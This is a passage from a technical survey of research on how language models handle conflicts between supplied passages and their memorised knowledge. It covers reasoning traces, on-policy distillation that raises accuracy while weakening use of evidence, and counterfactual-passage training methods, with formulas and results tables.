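RAFT, which trains models with distractors, uses target responses that give a reason and then an answer. For the Oberoi question, the reason quotes both golden passages, including the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", with markers around each quotation. The answer is "Delhi". Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct answer before it wrote the reasons, so the reasons justify an answer it already had.

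If the reasoning $z$ has $m$ tokens and comes before the answer $a$, the loss for a question $q$ with context $c$ is

$$\ell = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P_\theta(z_k \mid q, c, z_{<k}) \;-\; \log P_\theta(a \mid q, c, z)$$

The reasoning names Delhi before the model reaches the answer, so the last term is close to zero and nearly all of the training signal comes from the reasoning. When the reasoning quotes the passage, that signal favours reading over recall. Suppose the model gives each of the 13 words in the quoted sentence a probability of 0.95 if it copies from the passage and 0.3 if it doesn't. Counting each word as one token, the loss on the quotation is 0.67 with copying and 15.65 without. The losses for the bare answer are only 0.11 and 1.61, using the earlier probabilities of 0.9 from reading and 0.2 from recall.

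The model could still misquote a surprising passage, because what it remembers can conflict with the text while it is quoting as well as while it is answering. If the passage put the head office in Jaipur, the model could copy the first twelve words and then write "Delhi" from memory.

Zhang and colleagues trained RAFT with and without the reasoning:

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change |
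|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 68.30 | 73.30 | +5.00 |
| HotpotQA | 25.62 | 35.28 | +9.66 |
| HuggingFace | 59.07 | 74.00 | +14.93 |
| Torch Hub | 86.56 | 84.95 | −1.61 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 83.21 | 86.86 | +3.65 |

They suggest that training on answers without reasoning lets the loss fall quickly, so the model overfits to short answers. The three software tests are harder to interpret than the other two because their original answers already included reasoning. The drop on Torch Hub is also tiny. All the published scores are consistent with a test of 186 questions, which would make the drop three questions.

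In these tests, a model can also misread the passage in its reasoning and still answer correctly. One question asks for a screenwriter who worked on *Evolution* and on a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. RAFT correctly answered David Weissman, but its reasoning, which referred to the documents without quoting them, named Cage and Leoni as the stars of *Evolution*. According to the passages, they starred in *The Family Man*, which Weissman also wrote.

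Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, tested the effect of quotation more directly. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate 7,739 examples of reasoning with supporting quotations inserted. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Some versions also earned a reward for quoting text that really appeared in the context. The F1 scores below include CofCA, a test that uses altered Wikipedia passages:

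| Training, each row adding to the last | Average of four ordinary tests | CofCA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| Imitating reasoning with quotations | 46.2 | 59.2 |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 53.7 | 57.3 |
| Reward for quoting the context | 55.2 | 60.6 |
| Second dataset with longer contexts | 56.8 | 64.6 |

Rewarding correct answers raised the average on ordinary tests by 7.5 points but slightly lowered the CofCA score. Adding a reward for quotation then raised the CofCA score by 3.3 points. This is fairly good evidence that quoting helps a model follow its context, although the comparison covers only one model and doesn't include how often it answered from memory. The quotation reward is also easy to earn, since any sentence from the context counts, even an irrelevant one.

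### Explaining a choice between disagreeing pages

A model can also use reasoning to compare sources. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected Google results for unambiguous factual questions and found that about 25% had results supporting different answers. For example, results for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album included dates in 2003 and 2011. These are inter-context conflicts, meaning the sources disagree with each other, so a model can resolve them without contradicting the whole prompt.

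For the QACC dataset, human annotators chose the correct answer to each question and explained the choice in one sentence. Their most common reason was that most of the results agreed. They also cited the trustworthiness of the source or a match with what they already knew, so some of the explanations rely on the annotators' memory.

The researchers fine-tuned Phi-3-Medium, a model with 14 billion parameters, on about 700 of these questions. They also prompted three models with a single worked example. The table shows exact-match scores when the models only answered and when they explained first:

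| Model | Conflicting results: answer only | Explain first | No conflict: answer only | Explain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 42.5 | 38.7 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Claude 3, prompted | 35.8 | 40.1 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| Phi-3, prompted | 42.5 | 43.5 | 52.0 | 55.8 |
| Phi-3, fine-tuned | 44.4 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 57.3 |

When the results conflicted, prompting the model for explanations had mixed effects, while training it on explanations produced a gain of only 2.9 points, or about six questions. The gain from training was 5.9 points when the results didn't conflict. Training on explanations therefore seems to have improved the model's answers in general more than its handling of conflicts.

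Much of the gain didn't depend on reasoning before the answer. Over the whole test, Phi-3 scored 49.6 when trained to answer only, 54.7 when trained to explain first and 53.8 when trained to answer first and explain afterwards. An explanation that comes after the answer can't influence it. The training itself may have helped, or the changed prompt may have, since the answer-first format also raised the untuned model's score from 49.6 to 51.4.

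Later work trains models to write more structured comparisons. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) fine-tunes them to assess each document, identify the type of conflict and then answer or decline. Models that were only prompted did not reliably decide whether to answer. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) trains models on records of debates between candidate answers. It also reports that fine-tuning on knowledge conflicts can make a model's answers empty, too short or incomplete.

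### Reasoning about whether to trust the context

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, trained models to reason about a conflict between one passage and their own memory. Their goal is *situated faithfulness*, which means answering correctly whether the context is right or wrong. They measure it as

$$SF = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{Acc}_t + \text{Acc}_f\right)$$

where $\text{Acc}_t$ is accuracy with true contexts and $\text{Acc}_f$ is accuracy with false ones. A false context can't supply the correct answer, so $\text{Acc}_f$ cannot exceed the model's closed-book accuracy. This differs from counterfactual accuracy, which would count the false context's answer as a success.

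In the prompted version, the model first answers from memory and from the context separately, then writes out how confident it is in each answer and chooses one. For the trained version, the researchers had the model write pairs of arguments about the same question. One defended the correct source. To get the other, they told the model that the wrong source was right and asked it to explain why. Training then made the first kind of argument more likely than the second. Averaged over six sets of questions, Llama-3-8B scored:

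| Method | True context | False context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer using the context | 91.8 | 10.2 | 51.0 |
| Prompted reasoning | 79.5 | 27.5 | 53.5 |
| Trained reasoning | 82.5 | 42.3 | 62.4 |

Prompting the model to reason mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Training it to reason worked better than prompting for both true and false contexts, so the model became better at telling them apart. With false contexts, the trained model's accuracy came close to the closed-book ceiling of 47.4%.

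A model was asked to name the city where Richard Daley was mayor for 21 years, and was given a false passage that named Philadelphia. Before training, the model correctly reasoned that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but still answered Philadelphia because the passage was so detailed. After training, it rejected the passage and answered Chicago.

Compared with direct answering, however, the trained model lost 9.3 points with true contexts and gained 32.1 with false ones. On these averages, the trained model would be more accurate overall only if more than about 23% of contexts were false. A developer with a reliable search system could therefore be better off without this training. Stronger models benefited much more from prompting alone, which raised the average by up to 17.8 points for GPT-4o mini and 24.2 for GPT-4o.

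### How reasoning brings up remembered facts

Reasoning can also strengthen the memory side of a knowledge conflict. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, gave models closed-book questions with reasoning switched on or off. Most questions required only a single fact, so there was little to work out in steps. Reasoning still helped all three models, and it often helped more when a model had many attempts at the same question.

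To find out why reasoning helps, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% (SimpleQA-Verified) and from 45.7% to 55.4% (EntityQuestions). The model did worse when the phrase appeared only once. It can therefore use the extra tokens for computation even when their content is meaningless. Real reasoning raised accuracy somewhat further, to 27.9% and 56.9%.

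The content of the reasoning must therefore help as well. The researchers took the facts the model had recalled in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. These facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal when given a list of the first nine, but named the seventh when given filler text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly attributes much of the benefit of reasoning on factual questions to better recall. A model may fail to name the venue of Oasis's first show when asked directly, but name it after recalling the band's early days in Manchester.

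Recalling false facts while reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct 71.1% of the time when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true and 32.2% when at least one was false. Some of this gap exists because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained across different attempts at the same question.

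These experiments included no passages, so they don't show what happens when recall and context disagree. But researchers building conflict tests should still account for the better recall, because a model may fail a closed-book question without reasoning and answer it correctly with reasoning. Checking what the model knows with reasoning switched off would therefore miss some conflicts.

### When an explanation helps and when it harms

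*Task Matters* tested how the value of relying on context varies across five kinds of task that used the same facts. The tasks were copying a sentence from the passage, answering only from the passage, answering only from memory, giving both answers, and answering from two passages that disagree. The passages varied in plausibility. If a model's answer from memory was that a boulder had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction was that Mars's gravity had caused them, and an implausible one was that a dance party had.

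Models had to write an explanation before choosing among four options, except in the copying task. They still had trouble using only the source they were told to use. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible.

The researchers then added *rationales* to the plausible passages, explaining why each passage contradicted the model's view. Rationales made models rely more on the context, which improved answers in the passage-only task and harmed them in the memory-only task. Repeating the original passage to match the length of the version with a rationale also helped in the passage-only task, often by at least as much, and did less harm in the memory-only task. Some of the benefit of rationales may therefore come from repetition. Reasoning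 that a model writes itself might have a similar effect when it restates the passage, but the rationales in this experiment were part of the input.

The study's evidence that a judge model's memory can distort its grading comes from 50 examples. GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Human graders agreed with each other at 0.90. In one example, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with honey, sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was that toothache can be treated at home, and the graded response repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the task was to judge whether the response matched the reference.

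### Why higher accuracy doesn't show that the model used the passage

When the passage and the model's memory support the same answer, reasoning can raise accuracy by improving reading, improving recall or just giving the model more computation. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between these causes. Testing whether accuracy falls without the reasoning doesn't distinguish between them either, because it measures how much the reasoning helps, not whether its content came from the passage or memory.

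In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) made two versions of the evidence for each question, such as one with the comedian Jimmy Fallon's true birthplace and one with a false birthplace. A model reasoned from one version and then answered with the other in its prompt. In one set-up, the model continued from its own reasoning. In the other, it received that reasoning as part of a new request, with the new evidence placed last.

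On HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b either continued from its own reasoning or received that reasoning in a new request. When the reasoning agreed with the evidence, having it raised accuracy by 4.7 points in both set-ups. When they disagreed, the answer followed the current evidence only 24% of the time if the model continued from its own reasoning, but 78% of the time in the new request. The model therefore used the passages very differently in the two set-ups, despite the same accuracy gain. For two of the three models tested this way, most of the difference between the set-ups came from the order of the inputs.

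The final answer depended mainly on the conclusion of the reasoning. For two Qwen3 models, accuracy with only the last line of the reasoning was within 2 points of accuracy with all of it. Better evidence helped more when it arrived before the reasoning began than when it arrived afterwards. Qwen3-8B scored 35.0 on MuSiQue with distractors present throughout, 39.5 when the researchers removed them just before the answer and 47.0 when they removed them before the reasoning. If a model's reasoning has already reached a remembered answer, the passage may have little chance of correcting it.

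A model's reasoning is an unreliable guide to which source it used. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models false statements with different instructions and found 71 cases in which a model accepted a statement under one instruction and rejected it under another. The model's reasoning under the two instructions had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki both times as an astronomer who discovered comets and taught guitar, but it partly accepted the false claim that he was a politician under one instruction and rejected it under the other. The comparison left out phrases such as "the document says", so it shows that the facts in the reasoning barely changed, but not whether the models named their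 source correctly.

A model can also write reasoning to support an answer it has memorised. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, fine-tuned models to memorise wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and some then wrote arguments for those answers. This was less common in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models that had learned from a teacher's reasoning, although the two groups also came from different model families. *RFEval* (2026), which tests whether a model's reasoning and answers are consistent, found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning reduced this consistency. It also found that accurate models could reason inconsistently and that consistent reasoning could lead to wrong answers.

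## Distilling a teacher's reasoning: better answers, weaker use of evidence

Developers often train a small model to reason like a larger one, which is called *distillation*. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, researchers at Yale distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 4-billion-parameter one that answers questions about scientific papers. The small model became more accurate, but also more likely to keep its answer after the researchers edited the source paper to support a different answer.

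### How on-policy distillation works

In the simplest kind of distillation, the smaller model (the *student*) practises only on text that the larger model (the *teacher*) wrote, so it never learns how to continue after a mistake of its own. *On-policy distillation* has the student do the writing instead:

1. The student receives a question and a document, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
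2. At each token of that response, the teacher receives the same question, the same document and the student's text so far, and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the simpler method to watching a grandmaster play chess, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of your own moves.

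For a response $y$, the loss in the Yale study is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{r_t(v)}$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and $r_t(v)$ is the teacher's. The inner sum is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. If only two tokens are possible, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.15.

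As in ordinary fine-tuning, the loss does not measure whether the answer came from the document. The teacher's probabilities also depend on what the student has already written. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and ignores melting. The teacher penalises the words that started the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. Similarly, if a student's reasoning has settled on a remembered answer, the teacher may barely penalise that answer.

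### Two versions of the same paper

Most of the results come from QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. The researchers trained and tested on different papers. For each test question, they changed the one fact that determines the answer and left the question unchanged. One of their illustrations changes "improves" to "worsens" in a sentence about a regulariser's effect on calibration, and another changes a drop of 4.2 points to 0.4.

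They also updated every other mention that depended on the fact, because entity substitution can leave traces of the original answer. Human reviewers checked each test pair before any model answered it.

The researchers made three further versions of each paper: one with the key evidence reworded but its meaning unchanged, one with that evidence deleted, and one with irrelevant paragraphs added from another paper. They instructed every model to use only the supplied document and to state when the evidence was insufficient. A model that keeps the original answer after the evidence is deleted has not followed these instructions, even if it learned the answer in training.

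The study's main new measure is *bypass*:

$$\text{bypass} = P(\text{original answer with edited paper} \mid \text{correct with original paper})$$

Unlike parametric accuracy, bypass is measured only on questions the model got right before the edit, because it could clearly produce the original answer to those. Each model gets a different set of questions right, so each has its own denominator.

### Accuracy and bypass rise together

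The researchers started from the pretrained Qwen3-4B and trained it in three ways, using the same questions and the same number of training steps. One student learned only the answers. Another imitated the teacher's written reasoning, keeping only examples whose final answer was correct. The last went through on-policy distillation. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass | Correct abstention, evidence deleted | Claims supported by the paper |
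|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 | 67.5 |
| Imitating reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 | 57.0 |

Distillation raised accuracy on the original papers by 3.4 points and lowered it on the edited papers by 5.3. These changes differ by 8.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 12.4). A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would choose the distilled student, although it has the worst score in every other column. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) proposes that researchers publish a statement of such losses with each distilled model.

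The student's additional correct answers don't explain the rise in bypass by themselves. Bypass rose from about 9.8 per 100 questions for the untrained model (20.1% of 49.0 correct answers) to 18.8 for the distilled student (35.8% of 52.4). If the student had kept the untrained model's correct answers and bypassed the document on all 3.4 additional ones, the count would have reached only 13.2. This is a rough check, because distillation may also have changed which questions the student got right.

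The student's accuracy on reworded papers rose by 3.2 points, almost as much as on the originals, and it kept most of the gain when papers contained irrelevant paragraphs. It had therefore not simply become sensitive to any change in the text. The problem appeared when the evidence itself changed or disappeared.

The fall in correct abstention is weaker evidence, since a student that had become more willing to answer in general would also abstain less. The fall in supported claims is harder to explain by a greater willingness to answer. Experts who did not know which model had written each claim checked a separate sample and found that the error rate had risen from 28.5% to 38.3%. Written reasoning can raise accuracy in ordinary fine-tuning too, but here the reasoning became less faithful to the paper as the answers improved.

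### What the student already favoured

Before distillation, the researchers measured how strongly the untrained student preferred the original answer closed-book. They then divided the questions into four equal groups:

| Preference for the original answer | Bypass before distillation | Bypass after | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 12% | 17% | 1.5 times |
| Second | 16% | 24% | 1.7 times |
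| Third | 21% | 34% | 1.9 times |
| Strongest | 29% | 49% | 2.4 times |

The last column, calculated from the published rates, adjusts for the groups' different starting points. Distillation had a larger effect where the student already favoured the answer.

A model can have a closed-book preference for "improves" without having seen the paper in pretraining, because authors usually report that their method improves something. The edited version reports a less typical result. Some of the bypass may therefore come from general expectations about research papers rather than memory of the paper.

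The student probably didn't learn the test answers from its teacher, because the training and test papers were different. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, also found that this kind of training adds few facts. They represented facts as random tables of digits, which a model can only memorise, and skill as the ability to combine table entries in new arrangements. Students of a more skilled teacher solved 79% of problems with unseen arrangements, but students of a teacher that knew extra tables correctly answered only 13% of simple questions about them. If distillation mainly teaches a student to make better use of what it knows, bypass would rise most where the student already has an answer, as it did on QASPER.

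Training on this data also doesn't penalise bypass. Because each question comes with one document, the Yale researchers prove that for any student that reads the documents and answers correctly, there is another that ignores them and has the same training loss. The proof doesn't show that training will produce such a student. It also applies equally to all three training methods, so it can't explain why distillation raised bypass more than learning the answers did.

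### Changing one part of the method at a time

To find out which choices matter, the researchers varied four parts of the distillation separately:

| Change to the method | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard distillation) | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Slowly moving teacher | 54.8 | 41.5 | 33.2 | 59.1 |
| Faster-moving teacher | 51.6 | 39.7 | 35.4 | 57.5 |
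| Teacher told which paragraphs hold the evidence | 57.3 | 47.8 | 22.8 | 68.2 |
| Teacher shown the exact evidence | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 | 76.0 |
| Forward KL, temperature 1 | 50.7 | 43.1 | 28.8 | 63.2 |
| Forward KL, temperature 2 | 48.9 | 45.7 | 24.5 | 66.4 |
| Scoring only the 50% most uncertain positions | 47.2 | 39.8 | 34.1 | 58.1 |
| Scoring only the 25% most uncertain positions | 43.8 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 54.3 |

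Standard distillation uses a fixed teacher, but the target can instead be a running average of a teacher's weights as they change during training. A slower-moving average slightly improved every measure, but the bypass rate stayed far above the untrained model's 20.1%.

**Divergence.** *Forward KL* swaps the roles of the two models in the loss, so that it weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the student gives the one in the document a probability $p$ of 0.01 while the teacher gives it $r = 0.5$. The gradients on the student's preference between them are

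$$\text{reverse: } p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{r}{1-r}\right] = -0.045, \qquad \text{forward: } p - r = -0.49$$

Forward and reverse KL both push the student towards the document's answer, but forward KL pushes about 11 times harder. Reverse KL has little effect on answers to which the student assigns very little probability. This may be why forward KL reduced bypass on QASPER. Tang and Yang found that it also restored much of the missing transfer of facts.

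However, the student trained with forward KL at temperature 2 lost the benefit of distillation. A higher temperature makes both models' probabilities more even before the comparison. The student still responded to the document, with counterfactual accuracy slightly above the untrained model's, but its original accuracy was 48.9%, no better than before training.

**Supervision density.** The teacher can score every token or only those where the student was most uncertain. Scoring only the uncertain tokens made the student less accurate than the untrained model and did not usefully reduce bypass.

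### Why showing the teacher the evidence helped most

The largest improvement came from giving the teacher the exact words in the paper that determine the answer. Although the student never received this hint in training or testing, it became more accurate on both versions of the papers, and its bypass rate fell to 14.8%, below the untrained model's.

Part of that fall comes from the larger denominator. Bypass occurred on about 9.0 of every 100 questions, compared with 9.8 for the untrained model. The hint therefore prevented the increase that distillation normally causes, but it reduced bypass only slightly from the starting point. The student's main improvement was answering more questions correctly from both versions.

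This is likely because the teacher often has trouble finding the evidence in inputs that could be as long as 32,768 tokens in the study. If the teacher misses the relevant sentence, its probabilities reflect its prior about what such a paper would report, and the student learns to match that prior. When a hint gives the teacher the sentence, its probabilities depend on the text. The student has the same paper but no hint, so it can match the teacher only by finding the sentence itself or guessing its content. A less precise hint, which named the right paragraphs, helped less.

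A teacher's scores become less reliable on long inputs. *Beyond Teacher Likelihood* (2026) tested a similar 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher on pairs of responses of different quality. When the task was to extract data from several tables, the teacher scored the worse response higher in 40.6% of pairs for inputs below 8,000 tokens. For inputs of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, it did so in 64.0% of pairs, more than the 50% expected by chance.

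The hint may also need to be something the student can find for itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VC-OPD*, trained models to answer questions about images and gave the teacher either the correct answer or a description of the relevant details in the image. The teacher for their 8-billion-parameter student scored 97.9% on the training questions when given the answer and 82.3% when given the description. But the student whose teacher had the description did better, averaging 63.4% on science and mathematics tests, against 61.0% for the student whose teacher had the answer.

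Giving a teacher more evidence can make its student worse. When Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave supporting passages to a teacher that already had the correct answer, the student's F1 on HotpotQA fell from 69.3 to 67.3 (*More Informed Teachers, Less Reliable Supervision*). The teacher picked out correct responses better than chance, but in 57.6% of the correct ones it picked, its scores on balance discouraged the words of the answer.

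Two differences may reconcile this with the Yale result. First, a teacher that has the answer gains less from the evidence. Second, Huang and colleagues scored only the tokens the student had written, while the Yale researchers compared the two models' probabilities for every possible token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes single-token scoring as an estimate of the same quantity that requires less computation. Huang and colleagues also did not test edited documents, so their result concerns accuracy and not bypass.

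Studies in mathematics raise a different doubt, because showing the teacher a hint can help students even when the hint is irrelevant. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) found that students improved substantially even when the teacher saw solutions to other problems. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained students to move away from a teacher that had seen a solution. The students wrote much longer reasoning and scored far higher, whether or not the teacher's solution was for the right problem.

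The Yale study did not test a teacher that sees an irrelevant sentence, so a similar effect is possible there. But the study capped responses at 768 tokens, which leaves little room for longer reasoning, and more precise evidence gave better results.

### Training on both versions of a document

Showing the teacher the evidence requires someone to mark it in every training document. The other remedy, *Evidence-Paired OPD*, also needs marked evidence, but uses it to create a second version of each document that supports a different answer. A student that ignores the documents gives the same answer to both versions, so it can be right on at most one.

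The student writes a response to each version, and the teacher scores both as usual. A further term in the loss compares the two answers directly. Let $s(a \mid x)$ be the average log probability per token that the student gives to answer $a$ when it has the question and document $x$. If document $x^0$ supports $a^0$ and document $x^1$ supports $a^1$, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \bigl[m - s(a^0 \mid x^0) + s(a^1 \mid x^0)\bigr]_+ + \bigl[m - s(a^1 \mid x^1) + s(a^0 \mid x^1)\bigr]_+$$

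The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, so each part becomes zero once the supported answer beats the other by the margin $m$, which the researchers set at 0.20. The full loss is the average distillation loss on the two versions plus half of $L_{\text{pair}}$.

Suppose the answers are 4.2 and 0.4, and $m = 0.20$. With the original document, the student gives 4.2 a score of −0.2 and 0.4 a score of −1.5, so the first part of the extra loss is zero. With the edited document, it gives 0.4 a score of −0.9 and 4.2 a score of −0.5. The second part is 0.20 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.6, so training pushes the student towards 0.4. A student that ignores the documents gives each answer the same score both times, so its extra loss is always at least $2m$, or 0.40.

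The researchers tested the parts of this method separately on QASPER:

| Training | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, original documents | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Distillation, both versions | 52.1 | 38.5 | 27.2 | 62.3 |
| Answers only, both versions | 50.5 | 42.0 | 25.3 | 63.8 |
| Distillation and answers, both versions | 52.5 | 40.9 | 26.7 | 59.7 |
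| Evidence-Paired OPD | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |

Adding the edited documents to ordinary distillation reduced how often the student gave the original answer (bypass) by 8.6 points, but didn't increase how often it gave the new one (counterfactual accuracy).

Training on the answers to both versions, without a teacher, achieved almost the same counterfactual accuracy as the full method and slightly lower bypass. Most of the improvement in following the edited documents therefore seems to come from the pairs and their answers. Distillation raised original accuracy by 1.4 points. Kehelella and Dutta (2026) also found in *COFFEQA* that pairs of original and minimally edited passages improved a different kind of distillation, although their main reported gains are in ordinary accuracy.

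Evidence-Paired OPD recovered part of what distillation had lost in all four settings that the researchers tried. PeerQA contains 579 questions drawn from peer reviews of 208 papers:

| Test and student size | Original accuracy, standard distillation | Counterfactual accuracy, standard distillation | Share of counterfactual loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER, 1.7 billion | +2.6 | −3.4 | 59% |
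| QASPER, 4 billion | +3.4 | −5.3 | 66% |
| PeerQA, 1.7 billion | +2.9 | −4.5 | 62% |
| PeerQA, 4 billion | +2.1 | −2.6 | 54% |

The method kept 80% to 85% of the gain in original accuracy, but counterfactual accuracy remained 1.2 to 1.8 points below the untrained student's in every setting. With the 4-billion-parameter student on QASPER, bypass was still 25.9%, up from 20.1% before training, and correct abstention was 19.1%, down from 22.0%. Where the student had most strongly favoured the original answer, the method reduced bypass from 49% to 35%, still above the 29% measured before distillation.

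One reason for the partial recovery may be that the extra loss scores each answer immediately after the question and document, while in the tests the student writes its reasoning first. The student could learn to prefer the right answer when it responds at once but still return to the original answer when it reasons first.

### How far the result extends

The teacher and both students are Qwen3 models, and the students are small. A larger student might find the evidence more reliably, but it might also have stronger expectations about what a paper reports. The main tests use only questions with short answers that a program can check, such as a name or a number. All the documents are scientific papers, and news reports or company records could give different results because models have different expectations about them.

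The increase in bypass may also be larger in practice than the one measured, because the researchers chose which saved version of each model to test partly by how well it responded to edited documents. A developer who chose by ordinary accuracy alone could pick a version with more bypass.

The study doesn't report how the teacher performs on the edited papers. If the teacher often keeps the original answer, the student may have learned bypass by imitation, and a better teacher could reduce it. If the teacher nearly always follows the edit, the cause is more likely the training method or the student's existing preferences. Testing the teacher on the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

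## Training on text that contradicts memory or itself

The paired papers that partly repaired distillation are a recent use of an older idea, training on passages that support an answer the model doesn't remember. The loss falls only if the model learns to take the answer from the passage or memorises the new answer.

Training on both the original and the altered passage makes memorising a poor option too. In the earlier example about the First World War, the target is "Germany" with the original passage and "Taiwan" with the altered one. A model that ignores the passage gives "Germany" the same probability $p$ both times, so its average loss is at least

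$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)\;\geq\;\log 2\approx 0.69$$

A model that reads the passage can bring the loss close to zero.

### Substituted answers, KAFT and DisentQA

Longpre and colleagues tried this in 2021, after finding that T5 relied more on memory when it was trained on lower-ranked search results, which contain the answer less often. Training on golden passages largely solved the problem, but finding one for every question takes a lot of work. So they took the retrieved passages that did contain the answer and added a copy of each with the answer replaced by a different one. The copies amounted to 25% of the original training set.

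| Test questions | Memorisation ratio | Exact match, unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| From the training set | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New, with answers seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New, with unseen answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4 → 25.8 |

Accuracy on unaltered passages fell only on the training questions, where memorised answers had been useful. It rose most on questions with unseen answers, which suggests that the model had become better at finding answers in the passage. (Accuracy on SQuAD fell, however, when Goyal and colleagues added similar passages to Alpaca.) The conflict tests used the same kind of substitution as the training data, so the near-zero ratios may not hold for other kinds of conflict.

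*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) introduced knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), which adds irrelevant passages to the training data. The target is the passage's answer when the passage is relevant, whether true or counterfactual, and the answer the model already gives from memory when it is irrelevant. On PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, KAFT made the model 24 times better at following a conflicting context than "noisy" fine-tuning did, while the two methods gave similar results on ordinary contexts. If this measure is a share of questions, the noisily tuned model followed the context in at most about 4% of conflicts, so the ratio reflects the harm done by noisy fine-tuning as well as the benefit of KAFT.

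Most of the gain came from the counterfactual passages, but KAFT without them still beat noisy fine-tuning, as did training on relevant passages alone. Both methods avoid examples in which the model doesn't know the target answer and the passage is unrelated to it. Such examples teach a model to ignore its context. RAFT's distractor-only examples fit this description whenever the model doesn't know the answer, so the result is another reason to be wary of them.

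*DisentQA*, by Neeman and colleagues (2023), trains a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. For the altered passage about the First World War, these would be "Taiwan" and "Germany". The training needs counterfactual passages because an ordinary passage usually gives the same answer as memory, so the model could produce both answers from one source. When the answers differ, the user can see the conflict but still has to decide which answer to believe.

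### Preferred and rejected answers

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model the right answer but doesn't single out the remembered answer as a mistake. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does this by training on pairs of answers. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

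Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy of it made before this training, $\beta$ is a chosen constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.11 once the preferred answer is three times as likely as before and the rejected answer is a third as likely.

*Context-DPO* (Bi et al., 2024) uses this method to make models more faithful to their context. It trains them to prefer answers that follow the passage over answers that rely on memory.

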